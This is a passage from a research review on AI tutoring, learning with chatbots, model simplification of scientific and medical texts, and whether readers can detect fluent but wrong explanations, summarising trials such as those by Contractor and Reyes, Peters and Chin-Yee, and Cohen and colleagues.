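Contractor and Reyes point out that comparing the AI tutor with another active teaching method shows how good it is relative to that method, but not how much it adds to students' usual way of studying. Students could also decide how long to spend on the task, so the result reflects both the quality of the teaching and differences in how they used their time. The human teachers taught a class, where a teacher has to keep going even if one student is lost, while a student alone with a human or AI tutor can stop at the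 step they don't understand. The trial therefore gives a reason to prefer this AI tutor to that class, but it can't show that the model explained physics better than the human teachers would have one to one.

However, Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a school maths study in which an AI tutor taught less effectively than human teachers and struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

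### An ordinary chatbot and an essay

Many people who want an explanation use a general chatbot instead of a tutoring program, and the chatbot will also do the work for them if they ask. Contractor and Reyes studied this situation at Middlebury College in spring 2025.

In one experiment, 211 undergraduates each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Roughly half could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a browser tab. The others could search the web but had to avoid AI. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without any help.

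Students without AI got 56.3 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to it scored 7.2 points higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (SD). That would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 61 per cent of it. A week later, the researchers gave everyone an unannounced second test, and the AI group still scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher.

Neither figure is very reliable. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the lead to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the remaining lead could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The AI group also did better, by 0.24 SD, on essays that students wrote unaided in the same session, but that difference is uncertain too.

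The average combines students who used ChatGPT in very different ways. The researchers had an assistant read the chat logs, and found that 61 per cent of the students who used it only worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. Another 9 per cent only had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did both. The table shows the difference between each group and the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

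| Use of ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Did both | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who let ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit from it a week later. However, the bottom row describes only about six people. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject.

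Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised trials in which people learned with AI and took a test without it. The average benefit was 0.19 SD, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.29 SD on average, but they involve different learners, tests and amounts of teaching, so we can't tell from the two averages which teacher is better.

### When help lowers later scores

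Some of the trials behind that average found that AI did harm. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. One version answered anything, while another withheld the solutions and gave hints that teachers had designed. Pupils with the unrestricted version did better during practice, but on a later test without it they did worse than pupils who had never had AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, pupils with the hints scored 0.18 SD higher on later tests than those with the unrestricted version.

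Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a test without it. In a 2026 trial with programming students at the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues found that AI improved the exercises students completed but did not increase how much they learned.

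These were short experiments with set tasks. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a semester-long trial by the University of Maryland. Researchers randomly picked 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses, and the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. Course grades are a cruder measure than an unaided test of particular material, but this trial shows what students do with an assistant when nobody has scripted its use.

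Homework gives pupils even more opportunity to delegate. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and reports that those who took up AI also finished their homework 30 per cent faster. Strömberg and colleagues, in what appears to be the same study, found that the loss in exam scores was concentrated among the fastest finishers. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils did about as well in exams. Pupils chose whether to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but the pattern is hard to explain if AI's explanations were themselves the problem.

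Most of these studies measured whether people gained new skills, though people often describe the results as a loss of skill. The Turkish pupils and the developers were learning new material, and they failed to acquire skills they would otherwise have gained. To show a loss, researchers would need to know that people had the skill before. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a loss. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved performance at first, but once it was gone people gave up sooner and did worse on their own. Even this could reflect a temporary reluctance to make an effort. The trials were also too short to show whether years of delegation make people forget how to do things they once did well.

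### Who does the thinking?

Most of these results can be reconciled by supposing that people learn from an explanation when they still do the thinking themselves. Contractor and Reyes build a simple model of this idea, in which a student with an essay to write learns from both reading and writing. If AI tutors the student, each minute of reading teaches more. If AI writes the essay, the student no longer learns from writing and has less reason to read carefully, because understanding the subject better won't improve the essay. Whether AI helps on balance depends on which effect is larger.

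This explains how the same chatbot could help students at Middlebury and harm pupils in Turkey. It also predicts that unaided scores should rise if researchers keep the AI tool the same but steer people away from ready-made answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that tried this, and scores rose in four of them. One is the Turkish trial, which used teacher-designed hints. Another is *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), in which econometrics students received guidance on using a study assistant and their scores rose by 0.22 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues required pupils to take notes while they used AI to understand a text, which added 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Hou and colleagues led learners through a structured sequence of prompts and reported a gain of 0.78 SD.

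The other two experiments count against at least a simple version of the account. In Munich, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. When Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance, the students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in their exams, so stopping people from copying evidently doesn't guarantee that they will think instead.

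Comparisons between people who chose to use AI in different ways fit the account more consistently. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher than those who asked for answers. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix errors. In the quantitative part of StudentBench, students who solved more practice problems at the first attempt improved more, after adjusting for their starting score. But keen and able people probably ask for hints and solve problems more often anyway, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the six experiments.

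The claim that people learn when they think rather than delegate becomes circular if researchers judge who was thinking by who learned. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure thinking separately, for example by the time people spend on a task or by what they ask for.

Some results suggest that delegation isn't always harmful. At Middlebury, the students who used ChatGPT both to explain and to write did best on the first test. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps an experienced lawyer learns by comparing a finished draft with what they would have written, while a beginner has nothing to compare it with. If so, learning depends on whether people work through the text, and experts are better able to do this even when a model wrote all of it.

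*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. AI improved pupils' work while they were using it, but had mixed effects on what they could do without it. Tools that guided pupils through the steps looked more promising than general chatbots. An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies with strong causal evidence by November 2026.

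Human teachers can do too much of the thinking as well. The Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind* suggests this is a likely reason the supervised model did better than the human tutors in Eedi's first trial. The model kept asking questions, while tutors who were pressed for time tended to cut the pupils' thinking short. The more important difference may be that when a learner asks for the answer, a good tutor usually holds it back for a while, but a general chatbot usually supplies it.

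The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three trials that will examine this in English schools in 2027. In one, Year 10 pupils will revise science with a chatbot in its standard mode, with a chatbot in a mode that guides them, or without AI, and will take an unaided test one to two weeks later. If the guidance helps pupils learn, the guided group should do better than the group with the standard chatbot. Comparing both with the group without AI will show whether either mode helps pupils learn more than revising without it.

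## What do tailoring and follow-up questions add to an explanation?

Language models can rewrite a text for a particular reader and answer questions about it. People read plainer versions faster and find them clearer, and some evidence suggests they also understand them better. But models often simplify a finding by leaving out the conditions under which it holds. How much follow-up questions help depends heavily on what the reader asks. In one large experiment, a chatbot's advice about inflation changed people's spending but did not improve their understanding of inflation.

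### Plainer versions

The journal *PNAS* asks scientists for two summaries of each paper, an abstract for specialists and a "significance statement" for a wider audience. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared 34,584 such pairs and found the significance statements only slightly simpler than the abstracts. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then wrote significance statements for 800 of the papers from the abstracts, following the journal's advice to authors. Everyday words made up 76 per cent of GPT-4's text and 70 per cent of the scientists'.

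To test whether this helped readers, Markowitz showed 250 Americans five statements each, choosing at random between the scientists' version and GPT-4's. After each statement, they answered a multiple-choice question and then, on a new page, summarised the research in their own words. Two language models scored the summaries for accuracy, with no information about which version the person had read. The average score was 0.92 after GPT-4's statements and 0.72 after the scientists', a difference much too large to be chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the paper's estimates work out at roughly 65 per cent correct after GPT-4's statements and 60 per cent after the scientists', a difference that could be chance (p = 0.112).

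The evidence for better understanding therefore comes mainly from marks given by language models. Markowitz also picked the 20 pairs that differed most in vocabulary, so the benefit for a typical paper is probably smaller. Google's Gemini wrote the questions so that readers could answer them from either version, which means they test understanding of the statement rather than of the research itself. Readers of GPT-4's version would have lost no marks if it had left out an important limitation.

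Prucker and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied 200 adults with cancer who had routine CT scans in spring 2025. Half received the standard report on their own scan, and the other half received a version that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and radiologists had reviewed. According to Yee, in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, the median reading time was seven minutes for the standard reports and two for the simplified ones. A readability formula placed the standard reports at college level and the simplified ones at about the level of a 14-year-old.

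Patients with the simplified reports had 13 times the odds of rating their understanding of the text higher, but nobody tested how well they had understood it. The radiologists found factual errors in 6 per cent of the simplified reports, omissions in 7 per cent and inappropriate additions in 3 per cent. A patient who saw only the simplified text would have little chance of spotting a factual error.

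Models don't always make a text easier to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' extremely short summaries of scientific papers can be less readable than the abstracts. One likely reason is that such a short summary keeps the technical terms but has no room to explain them.

### Letting the reader choose the level

A writer has to guess how much the reader knows. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) describes a chat program that instead lets readers choose the level of each answer with a slider. The slider had five positions, ranging from college student to senior researcher. Sixteen people, most of them from universities, explored scientific topics they knew little about, spending 15 minutes with the slider and 15 with an ordinary chat program.

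Thirteen of the sixteen participants liked the flexibility. In the ordinary chat, seven typed a description of the level they wanted, and four of them had not yet seen the slider. When participants asked for a less complex answer, all sixteen wanted less jargon, thirteen wanted less information and twelve wanted a shorter text. The study recorded what people liked and how they used the program, so it doesn't show whether they learned more.

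Ten of the sixteen also said that the levels should differ more. To test whether models could write more distinct levels, Panigrahi and August gave several models from 2025 a set of 98 questions written by scientists, along with expert answers, and had each model write all five levels. They measured total length, the number of separate facts, and jargon, defined as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. All three should rise at each of the four steps from the simplest version to the most complex. The table shows how often they did.

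| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models nearly always wrote longer explanations for more advanced readers, but the explanations were often no more advanced. The test is strict because all four steps must go the right way. If each step were a coin toss, that would happen only 6 per cent of the time, so most of these figures are well above chance. Panigrahi and August call one later score of 51 per cent "close to chance level", which would be right only if the test had a single step.

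Most of the failures are between advanced audiences. Every model used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student in at least 88 per cent of cases, but GPT-5.1 used more for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher in only 28 per cent. It is hard to say what a senior researcher needs that a postdoc doesn't, so some of these failures may not matter. The models did better when the audiences were further apart (a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert). For these audiences, Claude with reasoning increased the jargon at every step for 80 per cent of the questions.

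Earlier models had trouble even with simple explanations. *ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google Bard, and Microsoft Bing to Improve Health Literacy* (2023) reports that four chatbots asked to explain medical conditions to a first grader, a child of six or seven, produced text with typical grade levels between 7.3 and 9.6. Grade levels are a crude measure because the formulas behind them mostly measure word and sentence length, so Panigrahi and August used other measures.

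### What simplification loses

Conditions and exceptions make a sentence harder to read, so they are an obvious thing to cut. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, quote the conclusion of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking other diabetes drugs. The treatment had no effect on the patients' body mass index. Here are three simpler versions.

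| Version | Does it follow from the original? |
|---|---|
| In a 26-week trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes more than a dummy drug did. | Yes |
| Dulaglutide is a safe and effective treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes. | No |
| Dulaglutide controls diabetes in young people. | No, and it is false |

The first version leaves out the exact doses, the other drugs and the body mass index. Its readers learn less than readers of the original, but the trial still supports everything they are told. A reasonable test of any simplification is whether the original implies it.

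The second version is close to what Llama 3.3 70B wrote. It may well be true, but the quoted conclusion doesn't cover safety, and this version leaves out the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week limit. The third version is the easiest to read, but it also drops "type 2", which could get somebody hurt. Many young people with diabetes have type 1, in which the body makes little or no insulin. They need insulin to survive, and dulaglutide can't replace it.

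Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

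| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

For three of these four models, asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the "temperature" setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random, cut the odds of such conclusions by about three-quarters, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't change it.

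Human experts did much better on the same kind of task. Specialists who summarise medical papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, generalised about as often as the papers did. The odds of generalising were nearly five times higher for models summarising the same papers. However, these specialists write for other experts, and a university press office might have done worse.

Some of the counted changes are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a model wrote "does not", which most readers would see as little different. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked each summary only against its source, and did not judge whether the broader claim was true. Their figures are therefore best read as a rate of unsupported broadening, and the rate of false claims must be lower.

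Llama 3.3 70B, the worst model in the table, also simplified the Munich patients' CT reports. A report on one patient's scan leaves less room for this mistake because it contains no claims about patients in general. A model that explains scan results acceptably may therefore be a poor choice for explaining a clinical trial to the same patient.

Developers have released many newer models since Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. More recent work suggests two ways the problem could arise. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that lay people, scientists and two leading models interpret sentences such as "parental warmth is protective" differently. If a model interprets such a sentence more broadly than its author intended, its summary will also be too broad. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in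 some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, where authors tend to hedge more. Models often have access only to the abstract because the rest of the paper is behind a paywall. That test used a single model and a small set of journals.

Tailoring can also change which evidence a model finds. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, on questions from 20 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. The chatbots found more of the studies in those reviews when the user claimed to be a researcher who synthesises evidence than when the user claimed to be a patient or a clinician. Patients who mention their situation to get a plainer answer may get one based on fewer studies. They could ask for the evidence first, as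 a researcher would, and then for a plain version.

### Explaining in conversation

Even a good simplification doesn't reveal what a reader has misunderstood. Someone who believes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun could move a slider through all five levels of simplification and keep that belief. A teacher who began by asking "What do you think causes summer?" would discover the mistake at once.

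Linguists have studied such moves in "5 Levels", a *WIRED* magazine video series in which an expert explains one subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and a colleague. Booshehri and colleagues labelled the conversations with 20 "explanatory acts", which include elaborating on a point, drawing an analogy and asking a question to test understanding. In a conversation about virtual reality, the expert asks a college student for a basic sense of what latency is, and the student says it is a time delay in rendering the picture. The expert can then skip the definition and talk about where the delay comes from. An analogy would build on something the student already knows, and a further question would show whether the analogy had helped.

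Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, used these conversations for an early comparison of a model with human explainers. They took the conversations with college students on eleven scientific and technical subjects and stopped each one whenever the student had just spoken. Three hired raters then ranked three possible replies:

- the expert's actual reply,
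- a reply by GPT-4, which had the conversation so far,
- a reply by GPT-4, which also had the list of explanatory acts the expert had used at that point.

In the conversation about latency, the expert said that delays add up across the whole system and that a television alone can contribute 15 milliseconds. GPT-4 without the list praised the student and explained that delays under 20 milliseconds prevent motion sickness. With the list, it asked the student to imagine turning their head and waiting a moment for the picture to catch up.

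Across 312 rankings, the raters put GPT-4 without the list first 49 per cent of the time, GPT-4 with the list 33 per cent, and the human expert 18 per cent. They put the expert last 59 per cent of the time. The replies with the list were about ten words longer on average, and raters often complained that they were wordy. When raters preferred these replies, it was often because they ended with a question that made the student think.

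The raters agreed with one another only slightly (0.167 out of 1), so their tastes differed. The comparison also put the experts at a disadvantage, because they were speaking without preparation to someone in the room, while the raters were reading transcripts. More importantly, no student ever replied to GPT-4, and a student's reply is what shows whether an explanation has worked. The study found that readers in 2024 liked GPT-4's next line, but it didn't test whether GPT-4 could keep a student on track for ten minutes.

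### When people do the asking

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, people who used a chatbot identified medical conditions far less often than the chatbot did alone. The chatbot could evidently identify the conditions, so much of the relevant information must have been lost in the conversation. For example, someone who asks about a bad headache may not mention a stiff neck, because they don't know that the combination can be a sign of meningitis. And if the chatbot lists several possible conditions, the person still has to recognise which one fits.

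People may also not be looking for an explanation at all. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 to find out why people who expect prices to rise often don't change their spending much. They hypothesized that many households don't know what to do with the information. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One was told about past inflation, one talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their own finances, one got both, and one got neither.

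Most people used the conversation to ask about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. This changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change their understanding of economic concepts, how uncertain they were about inflation, or how they explained it.

People had five minutes, and most of them asked for advice and got it, so it would be unfair to call this a failed lesson. But advice is hard to judge without understanding the reasons for it. Someone who expects higher prices next year may have good reason to cut back, or to buy a car now before it costs more. Which is better depends on their income, their debts and the interest on their savings. A person who knew this could have asked the assistant why it recommended cutting back and whether the advice applied to them. Without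 that knowledge, people had little reason to trust the advice except that it sounded sensible.

### What the reader has to supply

A conversation can improve on a written explanation only if the reader adds information the model doesn't already have. In Bean and colleagues' study, that information was the relevant symptoms. For a reader trying to understand something, it is exactly what they find unclear.

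A listener who says only "I don't understand" often hasn't told the model enough about what to explain. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) measured how a model's language changed after listeners signalled that they were lost. By a formula based on long words and long sentences, its explanations became about 15 per cent simpler for sleep and 14 per cent simpler for black holes, but 38 per cent more complex for Quarto, a board game. There were only 14 such conversations, so the percentages could easily have come out differently. A confused Quarto player may not need simpler wording anyway. In Quarto, your opponent chooses the piece you place. Someone who asks "Why can't I pick my own piece?" has told the model which rule to explain, and a longer answer with an example might well be better than a shorter one.

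Readers also have to make an effort. The maths students in StudentBench who solved more problems at the first attempt also improved more. Readers may get some of the same benefit by restating an explanation in their own words and asking the model what is wrong with their version. Someone learning about the seasons might write, "So the northern half is warmer in June because it leans closer to the Sun?" A competent model should catch this error, which a reply of "Thanks, that makes sense" would not have revealed.

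A program can do part of this job by asking the questions itself. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through a Google health app. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one of two versions of a program that followed set steps to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. People who had these conversations were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They reported this right after the conversation, and it would be useful to know what happened at the appointment. Still, the structured program has an advantage for people who don't know which facts matter.

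Another trial, *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), did test comprehension. People learned about hospital discharge instructions from a chatbot, a human non-expert or a human expert. The chatbot group scored 0.719 on comprehension and the non-expert group scored 0.650, while the expert group scored higher than both. The chatbot ran on a very small model, so a current one might come closer to the experts. Discharge instructions also suit a chatbot well because they already contain everything the patient needs to know, so the chatbot only has to explain it.

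A diagnosis is harder because the patient also has to decide whether to believe it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that lay people have few independent ways to check a medical recommendation. They aren't trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another, so they are easier to sway and less likely to notice bad advice. Follow-up questions help only partly. A patient can ask what else might cause the symptoms, or which test would tell two conditions apart, and take the answers to a doctor. But if the patient only asks whether the chatbot is sure, the answer isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same source as the diagnosis.

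## Can readers tell when a fluent explanation is wrong?

Readers often can't tell when a fluent explanation is wrong. Even in an experiment where a model's explanations clearly helped, people corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers. Explanations seem to help people catch errors mainly when people can compare the explanation with the question. Length, jargon and a friendly tone can make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

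### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with students from scientific and technical fields, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

In the first, 27 students worked on visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight candidates. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Others were heatmaps from a smaller network built for such puzzles, with colours marking the parts of the image that most affected the network's output.

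| | Alone | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students' accuracy rose when they saw the model's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. The explanation didn't help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. After they saw it, their accuracy stayed at 34 per cent when the model was wrong and fell from 65 to 62 per cent when it was right. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

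In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group solved puzzles alone. The others saw a model's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group, six that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly, and did not alter its answers.

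Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. The groups that saw the model's answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and the differences among these groups could be due to chance. But groups with similar totals can respond very differently to the model's errors. Each group of 20 students saw 80 wrong answers, four per student. Students with written explanations rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 13 times, an error recovery of 16.2 per cent. Students with probabilities did so 30 times, or 37.5 per cent.

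That looks like a serious drawback of explanations, but the differences in error recovery were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw different errors, because the explanations came from Claude and the probabilities came from the smaller network. Some of those errors may have been easier to spot.

The third experiment gave the opposite result. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. This time the answers, the written explanations and the probabilities all came from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers again picked the questions so that it got six right and four wrong.

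| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Experts' explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the model, which got 60 per cent right. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only its answers, and about 16 of those points came from accepting right answers more often. Students who saw only the answers trusted the model too little, since they would have scored 60 per cent by accepting every answer. Explanations that were merely persuasive could have fixed that, but persuasion can't account for the other 8 points. Those came from correcting more of the model's errors, and students who found every explanation convincing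 would have corrected fewer.

These results come from small groups, and even the best group left 42 of its 80 wrong answers uncorrected. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error recovery. One set is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear how reliable the difference in error recovery is. Nobody answered the LSAT questions without the model, so the experiment can't show how many of the model's errors students would have avoided on their own.

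The experts' explanations are a weak benchmark for how well people can explain answers. Researchers on an earlier study condensed them from a commercial LSAT guide to at most two sentences, and wrote the explanations for the wrong options themselves.

### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with some tasks and not others because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. They compare this with problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

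Many explanations don't offer this kind of check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program labels a film review positive and highlights the words that led to the label, which praise the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words show why the program chose the label, and a reader who looks only at them will probably accept the wrong label.

Whether an explanation lets people check an answer also depends on the question. For example, a person may have to find the nearest of a maze's three exits, with help from a program that recommends one and draws a path to it. The path proves that this exit is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't improve people's decisions, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

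The LSAT experiment resembles this second version of the maze. A multiple-choice question asks which option is best, so a reader given a case for only one option would still have to assess the other three. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and presented its text unedited.

A model's comment on an option it rejected could expose an error, as this made-up question illustrates. All bakeries in a town close on Mondays, and a certain shop there is open on Monday. What follows? The model picks "The shop is a café" and adds that cafés often open on Mondays. It writes that "The shop is not a bakery" follows from the rule but is less specific. A reader who sees only the first comment might accept the café. The second comment reveals the error, because the task was to choose what follows, and the reader can confirm this from the question alone.

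The visual puzzles fit the theory less well. A student can check a sentence such as "each row has one more triangle than the row above" by looking at the grid, but still has to translate the words back into shapes and compare eight candidates. Claude also had trouble counting shapes, so for some puzzles the researchers gave it the numbers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal questions better than pictures. But the experiments also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

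Researchers risk calling an explanation verifiable only after seeing that it helped. A fair test would have people rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone measures its effect. Fok and Weld made one such judgement in advance, when their 2023 review listed the experts' explanations from an earlier study among those that don't enable verification. Cohen and colleagues later used those explanations in their experiment, and students who read them scored 55.5 per cent, still below the 60 per cent they would have got by accepting every answer.

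### Explanations of false claims

An older experiment tests the theory on factual claims, where the question doesn't contain everything a reader needs. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. Some participants saw a verdict and explanation from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly. Others saw Wikipedia passages, both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

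The table sorts the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanation reached the right verdict, and gives the share that people judged correctly.

| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't make them suspicious.

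Across all claims, people were about equally accurate with the explanations (74 per cent) and the passages (73 per cent). They needed about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But the people who read explanations made more of their mistakes on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can check a claim against a passage but has to take an unsupported explanation on trust.

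People who had both could check ChatGPT's explanation against the passages, and they spent 2.7 minutes per claim. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 43 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for people who had only the passages. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 16 people, but it suggests that a wrong explanation can mislead readers even when they also have the evidence.

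Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim helped them when its ordinary explanation was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The ordinary explanation was right much more often, so people lost more than they gained. Arguing both sides resembles drawing a path to every exit of a maze, but readers can see whether a path is blocked, whereas a model can invent a fact for either side. For example, ChatGPT argued for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The argument for the claim put him third, and the argument against it put him fifth. Fifth is correct, but a reader can't discover that by comparing the two arguments. LSAT questions are different because they contain the information needed to judge each option.

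When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. Newer models probably make such obvious mistakes less often, so their readers may have lost one of the best signs that an explanation is wrong.

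### Length and persuasive wording

If readers can't check an explanation, they may judge it by features that have little to do with whether it is true, such as its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right, based on explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

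Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, people would rate the right one higher about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations, and 57 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The models' internal probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at 75 to 78 per cent. They therefore indicated which answers were shaky, but the ordinary explanations left that information out. People responded sensibly when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where such wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

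Doubting the model more often wouldn't have been enough, though, because people also needed to know which answers to doubt and enough about the subject to find better ones. When they overruled the model in the multiple-choice part, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Length still seems to matter with newer models, since the law professors who compared Gemini's answers with their colleagues' also tended to choose the longer one.

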